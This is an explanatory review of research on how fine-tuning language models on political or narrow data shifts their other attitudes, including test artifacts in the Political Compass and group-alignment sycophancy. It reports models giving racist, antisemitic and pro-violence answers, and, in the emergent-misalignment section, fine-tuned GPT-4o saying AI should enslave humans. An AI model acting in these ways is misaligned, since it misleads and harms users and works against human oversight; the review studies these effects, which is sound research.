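By another measure, the right-trained economics models ended up as moderates. On 1,506 Pew Research Center survey questions, GPT-4.1's answers were originally somewhat closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. Econ-Right and Econ-Right-Assistant were about equally close to both. Music-Right was closer to Republicans, particularly on guns.

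### Extreme answers on both sides

Models with moderate averages still gave some extreme answers. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts to elicit hard-right views, such as racism and antisemitism, and 85 to elicit hard-left views, such as support for revolutionary violence. The judge scored each answer from 0 (no extreme content) to 1. Some right-trained models endorsed claims about innate racial differences in intelligence, and Music-Right made antisemitic claims. Econ-Left argued that political violence is often necessary.

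| Model | Hard-right test | Hard-left test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before training | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Econ-Right | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Econ-Balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Econ-Left | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Music-Right | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Music-Left | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| HR-DEI-Focus | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Econ-Right scored higher than the original model on both tests, with a slightly higher score on the hard-left one. A simple move to the right would not raise both scores. Training seems to have also made GPT-4.1 more willing to go along with a leading question, whatever the question's politics. Econ-Balanced, which was trained without slanted data, scored the same as Econ-Right on the hard-right test.

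But Econ-Balanced and Econ-Right did score differently in a rerun of the hard-right test with five answers per prompt. The original model scored 0.14, Econ-Balanced 0.29 and Econ-Right 0.40. Training on balanced data therefore raised the score more than half as much as training on right-leaning data, and the right-leaning content may account for the difference.

The scale makes middling scores hard to interpret. The judge rated how strongly the model resisted, and the researchers subtracted that rating from 1 to get the extremity score. A model that declines a hateful premise with only a brief explanation scores between 0.2 and 0.4. An average of 0.28 could therefore come from a few shocking answers among many firm rejections, or from many brief refusals. The published examples show that some of Econ-Right's answers were shocking, but not how many. Music-Right's 0.65 is too high to come from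 brief refusals alone.

### Other models, mixed data and human-written text

The effect is weaker in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Econ-Right shifted by -0.039 and Econ-Left by +0.087. Econ-Balanced shifted by -0.060, further right than Econ-Right, so in this model the right-leaning content seems to have added nothing to the average shift in open-ended answers. The right-leaning data did have the larger effect on forced choices, where the share of left-coded picks fell from 39% to 21% for Econ-Right and to 32% for Econ-Balanced.

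Training Gemma on the 100 Music-Right answers shifted it right on cultural taste (-0.17) and education (-0.15), but left on criminal justice (+0.07) and non-Western politics (+0.10). The same data shifted GPT-4.1 to the right on all four. The two models could have reached different endpoints because the endpoint depends on each model's own associations. But the training methods also differed, since the researchers trained only a small set of added weights in Gemma.

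Mixing in harmless data reduced the political shifts. Adding 200 answers to everyday and programming questions to the 200 economics answers halved Econ-Left's shift to +0.10, though it remained significant in all ten categories. Econ-Right's shift fell to -0.02 and remained significant only for the environment and science. The researchers attribute this difference to GPT-4.1's original left lean, which works against the right-leaning data. The harmless answers may also have pulled the model back towards its original behavior in general, because the original GPT-4.1 wrote them.

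Training on text by human authors has a similar effect, so the effect is not limited to AI-written answers. For one pair of models, Graham and colleagues used questions and answers from the websites of think tanks, such as the conservative Heritage Foundation and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The shifts were -0.07 and +0.11. On the extreme-views prompts, the share of answers that scored at least 0.7 rose from 0.4% to 24.7% for the right-trained model and to 5.1% for the left-trained one. This is a weaker test of spillover because the training material was openly political.

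### Changes in how models treat the user

Training can also change behaviour that isn't political. Graham and colleagues trained one model on accurate answers about food safety, written in the tone of a wellness magazine. It then pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions or health plans, and its score fell from 0.74 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Econ-Right-Applied, trained on 62 right-leaning answers to practical business questions, pushed back even less, at 0.51. Econ-Right pushed back more than before training, at 0.82.

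Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied such changes systematically in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The researchers adapted four open models to 13 American demographic groups, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. They used three methods: a persona prompt, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The training data came from Pew surveys, and the preferred answer to each question was the group's most common one.

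The sycophancy tests used 200 Reddit posts in which people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had decided that each poster was. The posts were chosen to give little or no hint of the poster's demographic group. A separate model rated how warmly each answer affirmed the poster, how far it accepted the poster's version of events, and how much it hedged. Four more measures came from factual questions, including how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected.

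DPO training on Democrats' answers made models affirm the authors more, and training on Republicans' answers made models affirm them less. The first effect appeared in three of the four models and the second in all four. Training on Democrats' answers also made models give up fewer correct answers under pressure, but training on Republicans' answers did not.

The Democratic models affirmed the people who wrote the posts more warmly, but they also judged them more critically and accepted their version of events less, so the result doesn't show that Democrats' opinions make a model more deferential. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the shift reflects a moral stance carried over from training. A model that has learned a group's opinions about family obligations may judge a family quarrel differently without becoming more deferential. For the posts on which the two party models differed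 most, the most similar training question was often one that the two groups had answered in opposite ways.

With the same data, DPO matched the target group's opinions better than supervised fine-tuning in 83% of comparisons, and it changed the tone of the answers less. Supervised fine-tuning reduced hedging in all 52 models, by more than a point on a five-point scale. Since this happened for every group, it can't be a side effect of any particular group's opinions.

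Zhao and colleagues trained each model only once and didn't compare the real groups with random groups of respondents. Such a comparison would show how much of the pattern depends on the group's opinions and how much on other properties of its answers, such as how often its members disagree.

A single sycophancy score would hide much of the change. Averaging the seven measures made increases and decreases partly cancel out, so the average shift was only about half as large as a typical individual shift. Nine of the 52 models trained with DPO would have looked practically unchanged on the average, even though at least one of each model's measures had moved by more than a standard deviation.

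## How much of the result comes from the test or from training as such?

Researchers can tell where fine-tuning has left a model only by testing it. The model's score can change because its attitudes changed, because it now answers tests differently, or because almost any training would have changed the score.

### From 62 answers to two coordinates

Each proposition of the Political Compass, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The scoring formula is secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website and fitting a model to the results. Each coordinate is a plain sum:

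$$C = c + \sum_{i=1}^{62} w_i(a_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer to proposition $i$, $w_i(a_i)$ is the points that answer earns on the axis, and $c$ is a constant. Eighteen propositions count only towards the economic axis, 43 only towards the social axis, and one towards neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average for an economic proposition and 0.47 for a social one.

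Graham and colleagues' Econ-Right and Econ-Right-Assistant models ended up 5.4 points apart on the economic axis, a gap that about five complete switches would produce under these weights. Econ-Balanced finished half a point to the right of Econ-Right, which is less than a complete switch on any single economic proposition would produce. Music-Right, by contrast, moved 14 points towards authority, which would take about 30 complete switches among the 43 social propositions.

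No proposition counts on both axes, so the scoring doesn't create a link between economic and social views. If both coordinates move, the model has changed its answers to separate propositions. But the social axis adds up answers about religion, sex, authority and much else. A model that became stricter about sex and more suspicious of authority could keep the same social score, and the test wouldn't show that these attitudes were entangled. It also can't detect changes in attitudes that its 62 propositions leave out. Graham and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their open-ended questions, whose categories they chose by hand.

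The result also depends on how many axes the test has. Debevc and colleagues told eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models to answer as a person on the authoritarian left. On average across the models, excluding the smallest, 74% of the economic answers pointed left, but only 48% of the social answers pointed towards authority, about what chance would give. Left-wing economics and social liberty may be linked in these models, or safety training may discourage authoritarian answers. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but on a test with a single left-right axis, the result would have looked like a successful move to the left.

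As with Rozado's base models, a score near the centre can also come from answers that cancel out. In Gemma 3 1B, half the answers pointed each way whatever role the researchers assigned, as would happen if the model chose without regard to content. A fixed answering habit can also look like an ideology. According to Debevc and colleagues, a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores about 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis. The answers don't cancel out on the social axis because agreement counts in one direction on 31 of the social propositions and in the other on only 12.

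### Different wordings and different tests

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, showed how much the score could depend on the wording of the request. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed had forced models to pick one of the four answers. When not forced to choose, all ten models they tested often failed to pick an answer, usually explaining that an AI has no opinions. With a forced choice, asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion rather than how it "perceives" each proposition moved its score from (-1.5, -1.9) to (-3.2, -4.4), a shift of about 3 points. That is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. Across ten such paraphrases, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions.

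Newer models seem steadier when only the wording changes. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reworded their survey instructions for 33 models and found an average agreement of about 0.7 with the original answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language of the test still affects the results. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass to five models in English, Spanish and French. Switching from English to either of the other languages reversed the order of the two models in four or five of the ten pairs, although some of those models had been close together to begin with.

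Switching to a different test can change the result more than rewording the same one. Aldahoul and colleagues compared models with US politicians and voters by asking the models to vote on 1,221 bills and answer 46 survey questions. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the bills and among the most liberal on the survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE showed the reverse pattern. This may be partly because a bill's description often doesn't reveal which side is the conservative one, so the models' votes scattered between the parties. The models also answered as members of Congress on the bills and as voters on the survey.

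*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared eight leading models' answers to a policy questionnaire with their positions on 48 real referendums in Switzerland. On the questionnaire, the models were closest to left-wing parties. On the referendums, most were closest to parties of the centre and centre-right. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict its position on the referendums (rank correlation -0.25, p = 0.55), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. GPT-5.4 may also have known the referendum results from its training, since it matched the actual outcome in 47 of the 48 votes, including 12 of the 13 closest.

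Grok 4.20 voted no in 45 of the 48 referendums. It rejected 91% of the proposals where a yes was progressive and 94% of those where a yes was conservative, so Barmettler attributes the no votes to an aversion to change rather than an ideology. If most of the proposals had been progressive, the same tendency to vote no would have made Grok look conservative.

Comparing a model with itself before and after fine-tuning removes some of these problems. Suppose a score $s$ is the sum of an attitude $a$ and a habit of answering $r$. Then

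$$\Delta s = \Delta a + \Delta r$$

and a habit that stays the same cancels out. But fine-tuning can change the habit as well, as it did in Graham and colleagues' forced choices. Putting the left-coded answer first instead of second made the original GPT-4.1 pick it 17 percentage points more often, but Econ-Right 39 points more often and Econ-Left only 3.

The model may also adjust its answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues this from tests on six models in which only the asker's identity changed. If training changes how much a model defers to the person asking, its score can change even if its own default position doesn't.

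### Training on film reviews and mathematics

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) examined whether ordinary fine-tuning moves a model's score on the test. The study made eight fine-tuned versions of each of four small models, from the Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3 families, using one neutral and one political dataset for each of four tasks. For classification, for example, the neutral data were film reviews and the political data were news articles labelled left, centre or right. For question answering, the neutral data were mathematics problems and the political data were political question sessions.

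They gave each version the Political Compass with ten wordings of the instruction and eight combinations of generation settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. Discarding tests with unusable answers left 2,693 results. The wording had a strong effect, particularly on the economic score, while the generation settings mostly had little. The share of answers that changed with fine-tuning ranged from 27% for Falcon to 60% for Mistral.

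Training on neutral data shifted the scores about as often as training on political data. On the social axis, scores shifted significantly in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task after neutral training, and in 13 of 16 after political training. On the economic axis, they shifted significantly in 11 of 16 after each kind of training. Some of the neutral effects were large. For example, training Llama 3 on mathematics problems changed its economic score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for the political question sessions.

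The political content of the training data affected where the scores moved but not how often, although Kamal and colleagues conclude that it made no difference to the outcome. On the social axis, the neutral and political versions differed significantly in at least 13 of the 16 combinations in their own comparison. After training on general conversations, 72% of the changes in Llama 3's answers were to the right, while after training on conversations between US voters and chatbots about politics, 74% were to the left. The shift to the left makes some sense, because those conversations had reduced the voters' support for the right.

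The 80 tests of each version also repeatedly measure a single trained model. They can show that this copy of Llama 3's score shifted after training on mathematics, but not that another copy's would shift the same way. Still, the result undermines any study that compares a politically trained model only with the original. If a few thousand film reviews or equations can shift the score, the politically trained model should be compared with one trained on neutral material of the same kind.

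### Southern and coastal sports teams

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, expected training on a seemingly neutral topic to shift a model's politics. Terry trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on short exchanges in which a user asks for the model's favourite sports team and the model names one, such as "Clemson football". One copy's 99 examples named teams from the American South, and the other's 98 named teams from coastal states. If the model associated the teams with their regions' politics, the Southern copy should have become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

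Terry had preregistered nine questions, fixing them publicly before seeing any results. The questions asked the model to rate, from 0 to 9, its support for gay marriage, the immigration agency ICE, abortion, the right to bear arms, immigration, social welfare and each of the two main parties, and how big a problem it considered climate change. Terry read off the probabilities of the five most likely answers instead of sampling.

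The original model put more than 95% of the probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both trained copies spread the probability much more widely, and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved by several points. But the two copies moved in similar ways, and not consistently to the left or right. Both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. Both often rated their support for ICE at 0, where the original gave 5, and occasionally rated gay marriage at 1, where the original was almost certain to give 9.

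Terry then asked the copies to explain some of their most unusual ratings, 50 times each, and had the original model sort the explanations. Sometimes a copy defended its rating coherently. Other times it contradicted the rating, as when the Southern copy followed a 1 for gay marriage with "Marriage equality is a basic human right", or it took the rating back ("My response should have been a 9"). The coastal copy was less coherent overall, and one of its explanations for a 9 on abortion was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

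Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions in general. The original model usually denies having any, while every training example states a preference without hesitation. This could explain why a noncommittal 5 for ICE became a 0. It explains the ratings of gay marriage less well, because a near-certain 9 was already a firm answer. Those ratings look more like noise, which Terry also considers possible.

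The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right, because it had no control group trained on, say, favourite colours. Terry trained each copy once and used one wording for all the questions. The two datasets may also have overlapped, since several Southern states have a coast and Terry doesn't say whether the coastal set left them out. The result is therefore weak evidence that regional culture and politics are unconnected in the model. Graham and colleagues' music answers, which did produce opposite political shifts, included reasons and personal tastes as well as names.

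### Separating the content from the training

Opposite training targets offer a simple way to separate the two effects. Let $R$ be the shift after right-leaning training and $L$ the shift after left-leaning training. If the effects of the content are equal and opposite, and simply add to the effects of training as such, then

$$\text{shared part} = \frac{R + L}{2} \qquad \text{opposed part} = \frac{|R - L|}{2}$$

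This gives very different results for different tests when applied to Graham and colleagues' Econ-Right and Econ-Left. All scores run from 0 to 1. A higher score means further left in the first two rows and more extreme in the last two.

| Test | $R$ | $L$ | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean of open-ended answers | -0.20 | +0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Forced choices | -0.27 | +0.16 | -0.06 | 0.22 |
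| Hard-right views (five answers per prompt) | +0.26 | -0.02 | +0.12 | 0.14 |
| Hard-left views | +0.20 | +0.26 | +0.23 | 0.03 |

The shifts in average lean come almost entirely from the content of the data, so they can't be a by-product of fine-tuning in general. But both models share almost all of the increase in extreme answers on the hard-left test, so Econ-Right's increase isn't evidence of a link between free-market economics and revolutionary violence.

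The shared part includes everything the two datasets have in common, such as a confident tone. Econ-Balanced rose only about half as much as the other two models on the hard-left test, so learning to take firm positions may have contributed to the rest of their rise, much as Terry suggests. The calculation also fails when a model reaches the end of a scale, as Econ-Left did on the economic axis of the Political Compass.

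### What a sound study needs

A study needs several controls to separate the effects of the test from those of training as such. Training on neutral or balanced data measures the effect of training as such, and training toward opposite targets shows whether the content determines the direction of the shift. Repeating the training with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, shows how much the endpoint varies by chance. Paraphrased questions test whether the result depends on one wording. Forced choices don't depend on a judge, while open-ended answers are closer to what users see, so a study needs both. A coherence check shows whether a changed answer is an opinion or a malfunction.

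| Control | Graham and colleagues | Kamal and colleagues | Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or balanced training data | balanced economics answers | one neutral dataset per task | none |
| Opposite targets | left and right | none | Southern and coastal |
| Several training runs | none | three seeds, on one dataset | none |
| Varied questions | both orders of the options | ten wordings of the instruction | none |
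| Answer format | forced and open-ended | multiple choice | ratings, some with explanations |
| Coherence check | school mathematics test | performance on the trained task | sorted explanations |

Graham and colleagues come closest to the full list, and they also checked their judge against three others. Their coherence check is fairly indirect. All the politically trained models scored within one percentage point of GPT-4.1's 94.6% on the mathematics test, which rules out general damage but doesn't show that a model's political answers fit together. Terry's method of asking for reasons is more direct. Another option is to count how many individual answers point the same way, as Debevc and colleagues do, which can distinguish a consistently moderate model from one that answers at random.

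The largest gap in the evidence is how much a model's political position varies when training is repeated. Kamal and colleagues trained each model with three seeds on summaries of scientific papers, but they compared the quality of the resulting summaries rather than the models' positions on the Political Compass. That doesn't settle the question, because two runs can produce equally good summaries and still differ in their politics.

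## Why does training one stance change others?

Training GPT-4.1 on right-leaning economics moved its answers on crime to the right, and training it on left-leaning economics moved them to the left. The content of the data must have caused the difference, but its effect can spread to other topics in several ways. Training may change which character the model plays. Different topics may depend on the same neurons, or on directions that overlap. Training may weaken the restraint that keeps a chatbot from saying extreme things. Or moving a model to the right may mean making it reject facts that matter to many topics.

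Much of the evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task starts behaving badly in general. These experiments are about harm rather than politics, so they apply to political training only by analogy.

### A change of speaker

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the insecure-code experiment that commentators cited after the Grok posts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. Some said that AI should enslave humans. The rate for GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

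Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intent. Someone who slips a security flaw into a customer's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes one for a class is being helpful.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turn this into a general account. Like Goedecke's "personality space", it assumes that later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a base model can imitate. To predict the effect of training a model to give answer $y$ to prompt $x$, one asks what sort of character would say $y$ in response to $x$. The Assistant should become more like that character. Bayes' rule expresses the idea:

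$$P(c \mid D) \propto P(c)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

Here $c$ is a character, $D$ is the set of training examples, and $P(c)$ is how readily the model played the character before.

Suppose there are only two characters, a conservative and a progressive, and the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the progressive. If the conservative is 1.5 times as likely as the progressive to give each right-leaning answer on economics, ten such answers multiply the conservative's odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The odds now favour the conservative by more than 6 to 1. If the conservative also favours tough sentencing, the model's answers on sentencing will change too, although no example mentioned crime. If the prompts had asked for right-leaning answers, both characters would have been about equally likely to give them, and the odds would have stayed about the same.

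Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They trained copies of it on wrong advice about health, car maintenance and other subjects. Using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, they found the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training and steered the model with each. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o toward this feature caused misalignment, and steering the misaligned copies away from it suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm. Reasoning models that the team had rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

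Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found similar "persona vectors" for traits such as evil and sycophancy. Marks and colleagues point out that the same vectors respond to system prompts, examples in the prompt and fine-tuning, which makes sense if all three select a character.

This account fits the political results fairly well. Graham and colleagues trained one model toward the right on economics answers written in a chatbot's tone, and it ended up economically right and socially libertarian, much like a free-market economist. Another, trained on a taste for country music, became authoritarian as well as right-wing, much like the stereotype of a country music fan.

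But it's easy to find a character that fits once the results are in. Before the experiment, someone could just as easily have guessed that the economics answers came from a conservative politician, and so predicted a different position on the social axis. Terry made a prediction in advance, about Southern and coastal sports teams, and it failed, although the experiment was small.

The result of the control in which users asked for insecure code has another possible explanation. A model is more likely to write insecure code if someone asks for it, so it has less to learn from those examples, and training may have changed its weights less. A fairer comparison would use two training runs that changed the model by the same amount.

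Bad training does not always select the same character, either. Wang and colleagues found that different datasets led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, and that no mixture matched the effect of any single feature. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not give more wrong answers, while a satire feature could produce wrong answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is brittle. It found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures, and it attributed the apparent near-immediate reversal of misalignment by a few good examples largely to differences in response length. Wang and colleagues had also reversed the misalignment with 120 examples of secure code. This would fit a quick change of character, but the speed is weak evidence unless the response lengths match.

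### Why models learn the broad lesson

The persona account doesn't by itself explain why a model would change its whole character instead of just learning to write bad code. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that the broad solution is easier to learn. It fits the training data with a smaller change to the weights, and small disturbances to the weights harm it less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to get a narrower solution by training Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well and stayed meaningfully better aligned on other questions.

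The same may be true of politics. A model trained to give right-leaning answers on economics could learn "be right-leaning" or "be right-leaning on economics only". The second rule adds a condition, and nothing in the training data penalises the first. In that case, broad spillover would partly reflect which rule is simpler to learn, and would be weaker evidence of how closely economics and crime are connected.

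Different internal changes can also produce similar behaviour. In earlier experiments on Qwen2.5 14B, Soligo and colleagues compared two vectors that each made the model misaligned. One was the average difference between the activations of misaligned and aligned answers. The other was a vector learned in training that was allowed to change very little of the model. The two vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.04, but the changes they caused in later layers had a cosine of 0.42. Even if training selects a character, we shouldn't expect to find a single direction that represents it.

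### Shared neurons

Political topics may be linked because they use some of the same parts of the network. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested this in four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used the six-topic dataset that Chen, He and colleagues had made to measure spillover. For each topic they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of the model, ran both on the same text, and scored every neuron in the feed-forward layers (the parts of the network that process each token separately) by how differently it behaved:

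$$S = \sqrt{\text{average over tokens of } (a_{\text{right}} - a_{\text{left}})^2}$$

Here $a$ is the neuron's activation. Each topic's list contained the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. Neurons on all six lists counted as general political neurons, and the rest of each list counted as specific to its topic. The general neurons made up about 4.35% of the network and the topic-specific ones about 0.65%.

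About 87% of each list was common to all six topics. If the topics had used neurons independently, the expected overlap would be 0.05⁶, or one neuron in 64 million. But the score measures the raw size of the difference, so neurons whose activations are always large or variable could be on every list for reasons unrelated to politics. Most of the neurons were also in the top layers, where the model is close to choosing its next word, so some may control partisan vocabulary rather than opinions.

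The researchers then tested whether the neurons affect what the model writes. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while it runs. Copying the general neurons' activations from a right-trained model into the original moved its answers to the right on all topics. Copying the topic-specific neurons' activations mostly moved answers on their own topic. This is good evidence that political answers depend on both shared and separate parts. However, the judge could only label each answer left or right, so it could have counted a change of tone as a change of political side.

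Finally, they froze the general neurons during training, so that only the others could change. They measured spillover as the typical size of the shift on the five untrained topics, on a scale where answers run from -1 to 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, freezing the general neurons lowered spillover from 0.63 to 0.42 on average, while freezing random neurons didn't reduce it (0.69). Across the four models, spillover fell by between 33% and 40% of its original size. The paper describes this as a 20% reduction, which for three of the models matches the drop in points on the scale (about 0.2), not the relative drop.

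About two thirds of the spillover therefore remained when the general neurons couldn't change. Other neurons may have compensated for them, so the general neurons could normally account for more than a third. But another result doesn't fit the theory well. When the researchers raised the cut-off from 5% to 25%, they froze more neurons, including all the ones they had frozen before, and spillover rose again. With Llama 3.1 8B trained on crime, it was 0.43 at the lower cut-off and 0.70 at the higher one. They think the larger set separates general from topic-specific neurons less precisely, but that doesn't explain why spillover rose while the original general neurons were still frozen.

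The shared-neuron account identifies where topics overlap in the model but doesn't explain why they overlap. A conservative persona would also require some neurons that affect many topics, so finding shared neurons isn't evidence against the persona account.

### Features stored close together

A network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be exactly perpendicular, so strengthening one feature also slightly strengthens those at a small angle to it, just as adding a steering vector does. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) explain emergent misalignment this way. They propose that harmful features lie near the features that the narrow training data strengthen, so training strengthens the harmful ones too. The same explanation would apply to politics if, for example, features for market economics lay near features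 for tough sentencing.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues provide some indirect support. When they fine-tuned Qwen models on narrow bad data, the activations for training prompts and for unrelated test prompts shifted in similar directions. The shifts were more alike for test prompts whose activations already overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, at least at the last token of the prompt. A test prompt's activations before fine-tuning also predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in how well aligned the answers were afterwards.

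These correlations between prompts don't show that the overlap caused the shift, though. A change that affects every prompt, such as a new tone, would also make the shifts similar. Ong and colleagues also found only a weak link between cosines and side effects, which is a reason to doubt that proximity explains most of the spillover.

Larger models have more dimensions and should need to crowd their features less, so accidental overlap from superposition should cause less spillover in them. But Betley and colleagues found more emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 than in weaker models, and in similar experiments with open models, it usually increased with size. Crowding alone therefore looks like a poor explanation. Features might still lie close together because their meanings are related, as Kozlowski and Boutyline argue for adjectives, and a larger model could have just as much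 of this kind of overlap.

### Loss of restraint

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests and avoid extreme statements. If further training weakens these habits, a model may become more extreme in every political direction. This seems to partly explain Graham and colleagues' results on extreme views, because even training on balanced economics answers raised scores on both the hard-right and the hard-left test.

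OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) studied the internal features that training on bad advice weakens, following earlier work by Wang and colleagues on those it strengthens. Many of the weakened features relate to answering questions and giving practical advice. The one that weakened most is normally strongest at the start of the assistant's turn, and restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models. But weakening such features in the original GPT-4o mostly had a limited effect. They seem to hold bad behaviour back, but something else has to produce it.

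Losing safety training can't be the whole cause, because models that never had any can also become misaligned. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had no training to refuse harmful requests, and training on wrong advice made it and the ordinary version about equally misaligned. Betley and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a base model, but they had to put their questions inside a programming task to get usable answers, which made it harder to separate general misalignment from the insecure code itself.

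Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested a related idea, that the training makes a model forget its safety training and fall back on the habits of the pre-trained model. If so, the misaligned model should do badly on the same questions as the pre-trained one. On their two larger question sets, the correlation between the two models' results averaged only about 0.3.

Betley and colleagues also compared training on insecure code with training to comply with harmful requests. The models trained to comply did so without becoming broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. Loss of restraint and bad aims can therefore occur separately. Graham and colleagues used leading prompts to elicit extreme political views, and agreeing with a leading prompt is closer to compliance than to volunteering a view. So loss of restraint explains the extreme answers better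 than it explains the shift on ordinary questions about crime or the environment.

Fine-tuning does not always make a model misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*) trained eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and, for 12 of these, on harmless answers to the same prompts. The models trained on harmless answers showed almost no misalignment, even on prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour. Training on balanced economics answers may be an exception, because a model that learns to give both sides of every dispute may also do so when a prompt contains a racist claim.

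Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without any training. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026), 16 narrow examples made between 1% and 24% of a model's answers misaligned, depending on the model and the subject. No weights changed, so the examples can't have erased safety training. The paper explains the effect as a conflict between staying safe and following the context. Telling the models to put safety first lowered the rate, and telling them to put the context first raised it. A strong enough context may therefore be able to override restraint, which brings this account close to the persona account again.

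### Rejecting facts

The economist Paul Krugman gave a different explanation of the Grok posts in *The Road to MechaHitler*. Language models usually summarise expert opinion fairly well, and American conservatives reject that opinion on some issues. Krugman's examples are the expert views that humans are causing climate change and that tax cuts rarely pay for themselves. Krugman therefore argues that the only way to move Grok to the right was to get it to accept conspiracy theories, many of which are antisemitic. On this account, training a model on one topic changes its stance on others by changing which sources it trusts. A model trained to reject what scientists say about the climate may also reject what they say about vaccines.

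An earlier experiment seems to support the link between accuracy and left-leaning views. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. The models tended to score left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones, and the bias was greater in larger models.

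A reward model trained on facts may pick up a political lean from the choice of facts. For example, a dataset of common misconceptions can contain many that are popular on the right and few that are popular on the left, and the model may learn that pattern. Fulay and colleagues found a similar bias in other developers' reward models, which were trained on ordinary human preferences, so some of the bias may come from the people who rate answers or from the underlying language model. The bias was strong on climate but also on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and it was weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

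Another reply is that political training often involves no factual error. Music-Right, the model that moved furthest right on the Political Compass, was trained on opinions about country music. Someone can favour lower taxes or stricter immigration rules without denying any expert finding. Moving a model to the left can also require it to reject expert opinion, such as most economists' opposition to rent control.

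Krugman concludes that no one can make a model "MAGA-friendly without also making it vile and insane". Timoneda's audit is evidence against this, since Grok 4.3 gave strongly anti-abortion answers to conservative users and still condemned Nazism in every conversation. Krugman's argument is more plausible for the kind of training xAI seemed to want in June 2025, when Musk asked for "politically incorrect" facts and received false claims about vaccines. It implies that spillover will be worst where the training data contradict well-established findings.

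### Telling the explanations apart

Domingues and colleagues note that the rival explanations of emergent misalignment make different predictions, but that no one can test them against each other because each rests on its own combination of models, data and training methods. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways. Political spillover probably varies in the same way, so the pattern across topics should be more informative than the average shift.

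| Explanation | What decides which other attitudes change | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change of speaker | the views of people who talk like the training data | the same opinions in two very different voices lead to the same endpoint |
| Shared neurons | which topics use the same neurons | spillover stays the same when those neurons can't change |
| Features stored close together | the angles between features before training | the angles don't predict the size of the shifts |
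| Loss of restraint | how strongly safety training held a view back | only extremes on the trained side increase |
| Rejecting facts | which topics depend on the disputed findings | training on pure matters of taste spreads just as far |

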